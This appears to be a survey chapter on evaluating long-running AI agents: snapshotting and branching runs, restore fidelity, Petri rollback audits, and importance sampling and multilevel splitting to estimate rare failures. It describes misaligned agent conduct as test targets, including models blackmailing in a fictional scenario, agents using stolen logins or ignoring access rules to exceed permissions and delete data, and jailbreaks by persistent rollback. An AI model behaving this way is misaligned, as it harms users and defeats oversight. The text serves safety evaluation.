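Some late states result from what an agent or user did weeks earlier. To capture such delayed effects, *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates people's work and daily life over 60 days. Each simulated person has fixed traits and changing goals, plans and knowledge. When someone acts, the simulator updates a shared world of facts, documents and messages, and can schedule a consequence for later. If two people agree to travel next week, their plans change immediately and the trip happens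 next week. Other people learn of an event only when it becomes visible to them, so a researcher may know that an experiment was inconclusive before a collaborator does.

In early versions of Gong and colleagues' simulation, the simulated people worked directly towards long-term goals, and the language model had them finish research projects in a few days that should have taken months. The model also favoured good outcomes, even when the prompt included an instruction to consider setbacks, and a separate model that chose between outcomes had the same bias. Gong and colleagues now give each simulated person smaller goals for each period, generate several possible outcomes from good to bad, and pick one at random. Another model then judges whether the chosen action could really happen.

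These outcomes are equally likely by design, regardless of how often real projects fail, so the frequency of a late state in such a world gives no information about $P(h)$. In one 60-day simulation scored by a language model, *E²Sim* had fewer near-duplicate actions and more meaningful chains of events than four simpler methods. Gong and colleagues say that the scores measure coherence inside the simulation, not resemblance to real people.

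The bias towards quick success also matters for other systems. When a language model runs a simulated company, every supplier may reply and every refund may arrive on time. An agent tested there would rarely face the unfinished tasks that build up over months of real use.

### What still needs real time

Clock jumps save only idle time. An agent that works for a week without a break takes about a week to test, unless the tester constructs the later part of its state. Nothing runs during a jump, so a slow memory leak or a filling disk doesn't get worse. Testers can imitate some of these faults, for example by filling the disk themselves, but only those they already know about.

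Moving the agent's clock forward doesn't change the time on outside services. A login usually won't expire, because the company that issued it checks the expiry on its own servers. The tester can revoke the login instead. Moving the clock too far forward can also make the agent's machine reject a website's valid security certificate as out of date, a failure that wouldn't happen in deployment.

Replayed events also go out of date. Jin and colleagues used data from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training cutoffs of the models they tested, so that the events couldn't be in the models' training data. A model with a later cutoff will need newer events, and testers have to wait for those to happen.

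Changes in users take the longest to reproduce. After six months with an assistant, someone may have stopped checking its work, stopped keeping their own records or lost touch with the colleague they used to ask. Testers can't produce these changes by setting a clock forward. They can avoid part of the wait by recruiting people who have already used a similar product for months, but the sample will leave out everyone who gave up on it.

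## Saving a running agent and branching from it

Testers can run an agent normally until it reaches a late state, pause it, and save its context, memory store, files and running programs. This spares them from rebuilding the agent's world piece by piece. The saved copy is called a snapshot, and each run that continues from it is a branch. Testers can start any number of branches from the same snapshot. If the branches differ only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's pseudo-random choices, testers can see how much the agent's behaviour varies from that point on. They can also change one thing, such as the wording of an instruction, and compare branches with and without the change.

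The history in a snapshot is on-policy, and the saved files match it. OpenAI could only imperfectly rebuild the environments where its long-running model's incidents occurred, and snapshots would have removed some of the guesswork. Reaching a late state still takes time, because an agent has to run for 90 hours before anyone can save it at hour 90.

### What containers and virtual machines save

Agents usually run their tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is either a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer. The usual way of copying a container keeps only the files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains that the coding harnesses SWE-agent and OpenHands use Docker containers, and that testers who want to fork one have to stop it, save it and launch it again,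 which discards whatever was in memory. Copying a virtual machine can preserve memory too. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the cloud service E2B briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory, including running programs, and can start many new sandboxes from the same copy.

Restoring an agent correctly can require saving its running programs as well as its conversation and files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, crashed each run once at a random point, and restored it in several ways. When the researchers restored only the conversation and replayed the agent's recorded actions, 6% of the tasks succeeded. Restoring the files as well raised this to 48%. With a live model choosing the actions, the figures were 28% and 34%. A live model can repair some of the damage, but its repairs also push the run off its original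 course. Some of the live failures may be due to chance, since the researchers had picked tasks that the agent solved in a clean run. When the researchers' own system restored running programs too, every recovery was correct.

If a tester restores only the conversation and files, the agent may spend its first turns repairing its machine, and the tester may mistake this for an effect of the change under test. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids the problem by banning background programs, so that everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. That works for training coding agents, but it is a poor way to test an agent that keeps a server running in deployment.

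A sandbox snapshot doesn't include systems outside the sandbox. If the support agent pays a refund and the tester then restores a snapshot from before the payment, the refund isn't reversed, and the restored agent may pay it again. Payment systems often recognise repeated requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents issue different tool calls after a restore, which gets past duplicate detection. Ten branches could refund one customer ten times, so each branch needs its own copy or simulation of the order system. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the tester also has to save the conversation separately, at the same moment as the files.

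### Restores that fail

Safety testers already have tools for saving long runs, but built them to recover from crashes. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a feature of the test framework Inspect that periodically saves the agent's messages, chosen folders and a log of events. It does not save running programs, and it can save only between turns. A crashed run resumes from its latest checkpoint. Inspect will not restore a run if the tester has changed the list of folders, or if a saved folder contains certain special files, which an agent might create while working. UK AISI's release notes also list a fix for restores that failed on large repositories in one type of sandbox.

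*Checkpointing & resume*, a guide to METR's platform for evaluating AI agents, says that most current agents don't support saving and resuming a run. With those agents, the platform saves nothing, whatever the settings, and gives no warning, so the guide advises a short trial before a run of several days. Restoring also fails if the agent software has been changed since the save, though a tester would need to change it to compare two harnesses from the same saved state.

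Restored copies of a state can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. They compared five restored copies of each state with a run that had never stopped. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

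The mismatch occurred because the snapshot had not recorded the original run's position in the stream of pseudo-random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position, all 24 states matched. The final score was the same in every case, so a tester who compared only scores would have missed the fault.

If ten copies restart at the same point in the random number stream, they all meet the same tool failures and are less independent than they look, so a tester who wants independent branches should give each copy a new seed. Comparing copies with each other can't show that a restore is faithful, because they can all match and still differ from an uninterrupted run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how well restored runs match an uninterrupted one, and found no earlier study of this kind that did. Exact agreement may be impossible with a provider's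 model, in which case testers would have to show that restored and uninterrupted runs give similar results on a chosen measure, within a margin set beforehand.

### What branching saves and what it costs

Suppose a tester wants to know how often an agent fails between hour 90 and hour 100. Fifty complete runs take 5,000 agent-hours. The tester could instead run five agents to hour 90, save each one, and run ten branches from each snapshot for the last ten hours:

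$$5 \times 90 + 50 \times 10 = 950 \text{ agent-hours}$$

The saving and restoring add almost nothing. In *RippleCP* (2026), which covers coding agents, saving took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring took 9.7.

But fifty branches are not fifty independent runs. If an agent misread its instructions at hour 12, all ten of its branches inherit the mistake. Let $p_i$ be the chance of failure from snapshot $i$, and $p$ the average over all the snapshots that could have arisen. The correlation between branches of the same snapshot is

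$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

It is 0 if every snapshot is equally risky, and 1 if each snapshot leads either always or never to failure. With $s$ snapshots and $m$ branches from each, the results are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{sm}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent runs. For $s = 5$, $m = 10$ and $r = 0.3$, that is about 13.5 runs, which would have cost about 1,350 hours. Branching has saved about 30%, not the 81% that the first calculation suggests. The result depends heavily on $r$:

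| Correlation $r$ | Independent runs that the 50 branches are worth | Cost of those runs without branching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 26.3 | 2,630 hours |
| 0.3 | 13.5 | 1,350 hours |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 910 hours |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 610 hours |

Above a correlation of about 0.47, the tester would have done better to use the 950 hours for complete runs. Adding branches doesn't help much. At $r = 0.3$, five snapshots can never be equivalent to more than $5/0.3 \approx 16.7$ runs, however many branches they have. Adding snapshots is better. Seven snapshots with five branches each take 980 hours and are equivalent to about 15.9 runs.

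There is little published evidence on how large $r$ is for agents, but it may often exceed 0.3. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) analyses 20,000 forks of coding agents' runs, each made by changing the agent's action at one point. If we exclude forks where the new action was invalid and assume that each run scores either 0 or 1, the published averages imply that the original run succeeded about 95% of the time when its fork succeeded and 40% when its fork failed, a correlation of about 0.6. This figure comes from short tasks and may not hold for a 100-hour run, but a tester should estimate $r$ in a pilot before counting on any saving.

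The right number of branches also depends on the question. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, branched from the middle of models' written reasoning, where the text so far is the whole state. To learn which sentences led a model to blackmail someone in a fictional company, they took 20 reasoning traces from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. To study how a model judged résumés, they used 500 traces per prompt and sampled one continuation from each sentence. The blackmail traces were all chosen because they ended in blackmail, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models would blackmail someone in that scenario.

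Branching can also steer runs towards rare failures, which requires different statistics.

### Comparing two versions from the same state

The correlation that makes branching a weak way to estimate a failure rate makes it a strong way to compare two versions of something. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a new safeguard reduces failures, and runs ten branches with it and ten without it from each of the five snapshots. Whatever made a snapshot risky affects both groups, so it drops out when the tester subtracts one failure rate from the other. If the safeguard shifts the failure rate by about the same amount at every snapshot, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

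$$\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)\,(1-r)}{sm}$$

Two groups of $n$ independent runs would give a variance of $2p(1-p)/n$. At $r = 0.3$, the branches give the same variance as $50/0.7 \approx 71$ complete runs of each version, which would take about 14,300 hours. The branches take $5 \times 90 + 100 \times 10 = 1{,}450$ hours, about a tenth as many.

The equal shift is a strong assumption. If the safeguard helps in some states and does harm in others, five snapshots are again a small sample of states, and extra branches won't enlarge it.

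Pairing branches controls only their starting point. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web agent had chosen and let it continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs. *RippleCP* reports a similar problem with coding agents, where the difference within a single pair can change sign from one attempt to the next. Each pair of branches therefore needs repeating.

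#### Changing one thing

Changing only one thing in a saved history is harder than it sounds. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by people, or taken from another model or another context, barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. An edit that the agent wouldn't have written may therefore understate how much that part of the history matters. Models also tended to bring back ideas that the researchers had removed, so a tester who deletes something should check whether the model reintroduces it.

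A test can also go wrong when the agent's history no longer matches the world. Suppose the support agent cancelled the wrong order at hour 40. A tester who deletes the mistake from the conversation at hour 90, but leaves the order cancelled, measures only the effect of reading about the mistake. To measure its full effect, the tester has to branch from a snapshot taken before hour 40, or repair the order as well. The state of the files can make a large difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents continued from their own earlier work.

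### Runs that end before the late state

A snapshot at hour 90 can come only from a run that lasted 90 hours, and those runs may be unusual. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) counts the runs that drop out. The paper studies how to speed up models by letting them reuse earlier choices about which parts of a long context to attend to. Wang, Zhang and Liu had one fixed agent work on 500 software problems and saved the first point at which its context was at least 60%, 75% or 90% full. Each snapshot held the transcript, the sandbox, the remaining budgets and the state of the random-number streams. They chose snapshots only by context length, regardless of whether the run later succeeded, and continued every method from the same snapshots. A run produced no snapshot if it ended early or if its context jumped past the range in one step.

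| Context at least | Snapshots from 500 problems | Solved by the new method | Solved by a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% full | 392 | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| 75% full | 271 | 20.3% | 17.0% |
| 90% full | 172 | 31.4% | 26.2% |

Each row is a fair comparison because both methods continued from the same states. Reading down a column is misleading because the last row covers fewer than half as many problems as the first, and probably a different mix. That may be why the new method seems to get worse as the context fills and then recover.

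This is survivorship bias, and in a safety test it can hide a problem. Suppose 100 agents start long runs and 30 of them have picked up careless habits. By hour 90, a monitor has stopped 20 of the careless agents, and 7 of the 70 others have crashed. Of the 73 that remain, 10 are careless, so their share has fallen from 30% to 14% although no agent has become more careful. The 14% figure is right for agents that reach hour 90 in a deployment with the same monitor, but it doesn't show whether long runs make agents more careless or what would happen without the monitor. To separate the effect of time from the effect of dropping out, a tester can branch from earlier snapshots of the same 73 runs.

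Padded and prefilled tests have the opposite weakness, because they can put all 500 problems at 90% of the context, including those a real agent would have finished long before reaching that point.

### Rollback in auditing tools

Going back is much simpler in Petri, the auditing tool used in several of the tests described earlier. One model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. The target model therefore has no real files or programs to restore, and its conversation is its whole state. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that when the auditor rolls back, the target's conversation returns to an earlier point, with no record of the abandoned branch. The auditor keeps a record of everything it saw in that branch.

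In the guide's example, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The auditor's instructions are to roll back liberally whenever the target declines or is lukewarm.

This makes Petri useful for finding failures, not for estimating how common they are. If a target gives in to 10% of attempts, an auditor that makes five independent attempts will succeed in $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ of audits. Results for two models are comparable only if the auditor tried about equally hard with both. The judge model reads the whole audit with the branch points marked.

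Anthropic included rollback in the first release of Petri in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced more realistic audits and 70 new scenarios in January, and later that year Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*, the current version by default has rollback on, prefilling off and a limit of 30 turns per audit, so a default audit ends long before a state like turn 300.

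Meridian Labs' release notes for 2026 show that even text-only branches can go wrong. Petri can store model outputs and reuse them for identical requests. If two branches started with identical text, the second could receive the first one's stored answer, and the two would agree automatically. Petri now stores each branch's answers separately and raises an error when a replay departs from the recorded steps.

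*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026), a paper from IBM, measures how much branching helps find failures. The researchers tested customer-service agents with a simulated user and took a snapshot before each user message. A model picked the message where a different reply was most likely to change what the agent did and wrote three alternatives. The test then continued with the one least like the original. On airline tasks with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, two complete conversations and four branches per task exposed failures in 43 tasks using about 1.0 million tokens, while six complete conversations exposed failures in 40 using about 1.1 million.

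The way the simulated user's replies varied mattered as much as the branching. In a comparison across three domains with 12 conversations per task, running all 12 in full exposed failures in 78 tasks. Replacing four of them with branches from chosen points lowered this to 75, possibly because branches of the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. The number rose to 81 when the simulated user also gave deliberately different replies at those points. The comparison also found more failed conversations per token with branching, but that figure can count one early mistake again for each branch that inherits it.

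## Estimating rare failures with importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Branching from chosen points can show that a failure is possible. To measure how often it happens, a tester can start many complete runs from the beginning and count the failures, but this becomes hopelessly expensive when failures are rare. If each run fails with probability $p$ and the tester makes $N$ independent runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by $p$) is

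$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

If a failure occurs on average once in a million runs, a test of a million runs has about a 37% chance of missing it, and the estimated failure rate has a relative error of 100%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 million runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives about 100 billion runs as the requirement for estimating a one-in-a-billion failure with the same precision.

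Statisticians have two standard ways to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Importance sampling makes the failure more common in the test runs, then corrects the estimate for that change. Multilevel splitting leaves the system unchanged and concentrates computing on runs that are already partway to failure.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a tester alters a model so that it fails more often. Let $\pi$ be the original model and $\tilde\pi$ the altered one, and let both face the same simulated users and tools. The tester makes $n$ runs with the altered model and sets $F_i = 1$ if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate of the original model is

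$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t)}{\tilde\pi(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t)}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the run's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. If each failing run is 1,000 times as likely with the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure, so 100 failures in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

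In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steered small open-weight models. They averaged a model's activations on harmful examples and on harmless ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its activations as it generated text. To keep the steered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities or steer only the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

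The experiments also show how much a small test can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, compared with 0.0015 for the worst of 25 rewordings. The smaller estimate is far too small to check with 10,000 plain samples, so it may be badly wrong. Still, paraphrasing a real late conversation could change $f(h)$ a lot.

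#### Checking the weights

An importance-sampling estimate is unreliable when a few runs carry most of the weight. The usual check is the effective sample size, which *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses to decide when to redraw its samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 999 runs have a weight of 1 and one run has a weight of 999, the effective sample size of the 1,000 runs is about four. A tester estimating a failure rate should also compute the effective sample size of the failing runs alone.

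A high effective sample size doesn't prove that an estimate is good, because it is calculated only from the failures that were sampled. Suppose an agent can leak data by email or through a website, and 90% of the original model's leaks go by email. If the altered model leaks almost only through the website, nearly every batch of runs will give an estimate of about a tenth of the true rate, with steady weights that give the tester no warning. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which uses the effective sample size as rough feedback during training.

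#### Which probabilities a tester can compute

The formula for $w_i$ contains only the model's turns because the users and tools are the same for both models and their probabilities cancel. Angell and colleagues use this to propose a version for conversations with a simulated user, although their experiments cover only single replies. This version would estimate the failure rate with simulated users. Correcting the estimate for real users would require the probability that a real user types a particular sentence, which nobody can compute.

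The same is true of most tools, since nobody knows the exact probability that a supplier's server will time out on a given call. Tools whose failure rate the tester controls are an exception. If a simulated tool fails at random 5% of the time, the tester can raise this to 50% and see many more runs with several failures in a row. To correct for the change, the tester multiplies a run's weight by 0.1 for each failure and by 1.9 for each success.

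The tester needs the probability of each of the model's own tokens under both models. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

With that access, a tester could also compute how likely the model was to write the assistant's lines in a hand-written history, but this would be of little use because any exact wording of a long reply is extremely unlikely. The tester needs the total probability of all the histories that would have the same effect on the model, including the users' side of them.

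#### Long sequences

Each turn multiplies the weight by another ratio, so small differences between the two models add up. Suppose the ratio for one turn averages 1 with a variance of $v$, and the turns are independent. With many runs, the share that effectively counts is about

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{1}{(1+v)^T}$$

With $v = 0.1$, this fraction is 39% after 10 turns and about one in 2.6 trillion after 300. Even with $v = 0.01$, it is only 5% after 300 turns. For long runs, the alteration therefore has to be very slight or brief. Steering only a few early tokens helps because the models are identical afterwards, so every later ratio is 1. A tester could likewise alter an agent for one or two turns of a long run, but would need to know when the failure begins.

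Yang and colleagues address this by training the altered model. A penalty at every token keeps it close to the original and grows when the importance weights become too uneven. The training needs a signal that rises before any failure has occurred. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, they suggest rewarding the delete command, because every such failure must include it.

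They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 with much simpler events, such as a given word fragment appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The probabilities of these events went down to one in a billion. The advantage of using such events is that their true probability can be calculated precisely from the models' next-token probabilities.

For GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained model put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth. Counting the compute used for training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Plain sampling was better for common events, and was about 60 times as efficient for an event with a probability of 1 in 390. The method's gain was also much smaller, at most 11-fold, when the text had to contain three given tokens in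 any order. This suggests it may help less with agent failures that can happen in many ways.

Other search methods can miss such failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through possible texts that favours high scores. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times as much computing.

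#### Rare inputs

Failures can also be rare because the input that triggers them is rare, which is closer to the problem of estimating $P(h)$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew random inputs from eight fully specified distributions, such as strings of Python code tokens. For each distribution, they estimated how often a small model's most likely next token was a particular rare token. They limited each estimation method to $2^{16}$ runs of the model (about 65,000) and used $2^{32}$ runs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

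Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to trigger the token, gave the best estimates. The next best method split the model's internal activations into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them into $2^{32}$ artificial samples. It did not search for triggers, and Wu and Hilton think such methods could matter when triggers are too hard to find.

Their inputs are much simpler than conversations because each token is independent of the others. They suggest replacing the random inputs with the output of a separate generative model. If that model were a simulated user, a tester could also compute weights for the user's messages, but only relative to the simulator.

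### Multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. It needs no probability ratios, because every run comes from the unaltered system. The algorithm is:

1. **Define the levels.** Choose a sequence of events that every run has to pass through, in order, before it fails. The last level is the failure itself.
2. **Start $n$ runs.** Continue each one until it reaches the first level or ends. Save a snapshot of each run that gets there.
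3. **Copy the survivors.** Draw $n$ starting points at random from the snapshots, with repeats, and continue each one with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. **Repeat** until the last level. If no run reaches some level, the estimate is zero.
5. **Multiply the fractions.** If $N_k$ of the $n$ runs reach level $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{n}$$

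Consider an agent that might use a stolen login to change something it has no permission to change. A tester could divide the path to this failure into six levels: the agent meets an access error, looks for another way in, finds someone's login, tries it, gets access, and makes the change. Suppose the chance of reaching each level from the previous one is 0.1. If the tester starts 1,000 runs, about 100 reach the first level. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from snapshots of those 100 at that level. About 100 of the new runs reach the second level, and so on. After six levels, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

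If the runs at each level are independent, the relative error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}} = \sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{1{,}000 \times 0.1}} \approx 23\%$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of reaching level $k$ from the level before. Plain sampling needs more than 18 million complete runs for the same precision. Splitting needs 6,000 run segments, each covering only the stretch between two levels.

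The independence assumption understates the error, because copies of one snapshot are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for branches, 1,000 copies made from 100 snapshots are equivalent to about 270 independent runs, and the error rises to about 42%. Plain sampling would still need far more runs for the same error. The error may be even larger, since after several rounds most of the runs may descend from a handful of the original ones. Raising $n$ helps, and so does randomness after the copying, because the copies will stay almost identical if the model nearly always makes the same choice from a given state.

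The copying also relies on faithful snapshots. *agent-risk* (2026) states that when a run continues from a saved state, the restored environment, context and remaining budgets must give the continuation the same probabilities as the live run would have had.

#### Choosing the levels

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles get through a barrier. In their version, the user sets the levels beforehand. The adaptive version, which Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader developed in the 2000s, scores each run's progress and uses the scores to set the next level, for example at the score that the best tenth of the runs have reached. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) proved that with many runs the adaptive version is as precise as fixed levels in the best possible positions.

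*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes a version of splitting that copies every survivor a fixed number of times, so the number of runs varies. The algorithm above keeps the number of runs constant, which makes it a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly extend, weight and redraw a population of samples.

Splitting depends on a score that tracks progress towards the failure. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules, have no natural score of this kind, and proposes learning one from data. A polite refusal may look the same as one the model is about to abandon. Methods that make small changes to copies are also harder to apply to text, because tokens are discrete. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore applies adaptive splitting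 to the model's internal activations.

### Splitting applied to generated text

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) paused a model at regular points as it wrote, and sorted the unfinished texts into groups. They then sampled about the same number of continuations from each group, however unlikely the group was. Each continuation carried an equal share of its group's probability, so if a group had a total probability of 1% and 100 continuations, each continuation had a weight of 0.0001. They estimated the failure rate by adding up the weights of the finished texts that counted as failures.

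Liu and colleagues showed that the estimate is right on average however the texts are grouped. Poor grouping makes it noisier. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the failure was a toxic ending, with a true rate of about 1.24 in 100,000. Each repeat used 14,336 samples, and the researchers ran 40 repeats:

| How the unfinished stories were grouped | Average estimate per 100,000 | Repeats that returned zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
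|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18× |
| By how toxic they already were | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38× |
| By the model's internal activations, later by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16× |

A toxicity score is a poor guide early on, because a story that will turn nasty may still look harmless. Splitting on this score was worse than not splitting at all. The model's activations gave an earlier signal. Random grouping had by far the highest effective sample size in the comparison, 4,085, but its estimate was nearly always zero.

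Even the best method here was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, compared with about 3,000 times in the idealised example. Its average over 40 repeats was close to the truth, but the standard deviation of a single repeat was 2.0 per 100,000, larger than the rate it was estimating. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 per 100,000, and Angell and colleagues' steering method had one of 3.7 on this story.

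With splitting, testers can reuse their runs if the definition of failure changes, which is likely while they are still discovering what can go wrong. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and re-estimated the rate from the same texts. At the lowest threshold, splitting with activation-based groups was off by 1% to 2%, while estimates from altered models were off by about 60% because those models had learned to produce only the original kind of failure.

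These tests use short texts. Multilevel splitting may be easier to apply to an agent with distinct steps than to a story, since a script can check whether the agent has found a login. However, nobody appears to have published a splitting estimate for an agent that runs for hours.

### Levels that start from prepared states

Some tests of dangerous capabilities use the same calculation as multilevel splitting. In the milestone method, testers divide a task such as acquiring computing resources into steps, start the agent from a prepared state at each step, and multiply the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded when the agent fails every attempt at every step.

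The number of attempts we can vouch for depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four steps, and testing recorded ten failed attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, we can say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, we can say this for only 10 attempts. An agent with files and a memory store usually keeps some of its progress.

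Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed from a state it reaches in deployment than from the prepared one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the test doesn't check it. Their example of how it can fail applies well to memory stores. Suppose one agent in ten has a note in memory that makes it ignore access rules, and only these agents pass the two steps of a task. Testers who prepare each step separately find a 10% success rate at each and multiply to get 1%. The true rate is 10%, because the same agents pass both steps.

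Splitting avoids this mistake by copying the agents that passed the first step, along with their notes. If testers prepare the second state by hand, they lose the link between the steps.

### Forecasting from the worst inputs

Another approach extrapolates from a small sample to a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a bad output for each query in a test set and look at how fast the highest probabilities rise as the set grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for large $n$

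$$-\log\left(-\log Q(n)\right) \approx c + d \log n$$

The researchers fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten worst queries and extend the line. In the forecast, each tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks the exponent of $Q$ by the same ratio. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about $10^{-2.7}$ for the worst in 10,000 and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000.

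Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

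The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A tester could apply it to late states by drawing histories at random from real logs and estimating $f(h)$ for each. If the tester wrote the histories instead, the line would predict the worst case among more histories by the same writer.

### Why an invented history has no weight

Importance sampling also shows exactly what an invented history lacks. With $g(h)$ again the probability that the tester's generator produces $h$, the deployment failure rate is

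$$R = \sum_h P(h)\,f(h) = \sum_h g(h)\,\frac{P(h)}{g(h)}\,f(h)$$

so each result needs the weight $P(h)/g(h)$. When Williams and colleagues replay random conversations with an older model, they in effect set every weight to 1. For a history that somebody made up, neither $P(h)$ nor $g(h)$ is known, so the test gives only the conditional rate $f(h)$.

In the stolen-login example, splitting produces about 100 snapshots of agents that have just got access. Together they represent a probability of $0.1^5$, so each has a weight of about one in 10 million. The agent makes the change in a tenth of the continuations. A tester who wrote the same state by hand might measure that 10% correctly, but would have no weight to multiply it by to get the overall probability of the change.

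Testers can estimate part of the missing factor from logs. If one real session in 1,000 has an access error, they can sample histories from those sessions, measure the average failure rate and divide it by 1,000 to estimate how often a session has both an access error and a failure. Invented access errors can replace the sampled ones only if the model fails about as often after them as after the real ones.

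## Checking statistically whether constructed states match deployment

Testers who have some real logs can check whether a constructed history, such as one with an invented access error, is a fair substitute for a real one. They need to check separately whether constructed histories differ from real ones, whether the model behaves differently after them, and whether it recognises them as a test, because one problem can occur without the others. For example, invented customers who never make a typing error are easy to tell from real ones, but the model may fail just as often with both. A replayed conversation can match the original word for word and still give the wrong failure rate because the tester left the memory store empty.

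### Telling real histories from constructed ones

A two-sample test judges whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell the sets apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and constructed histories and label each with its origin.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
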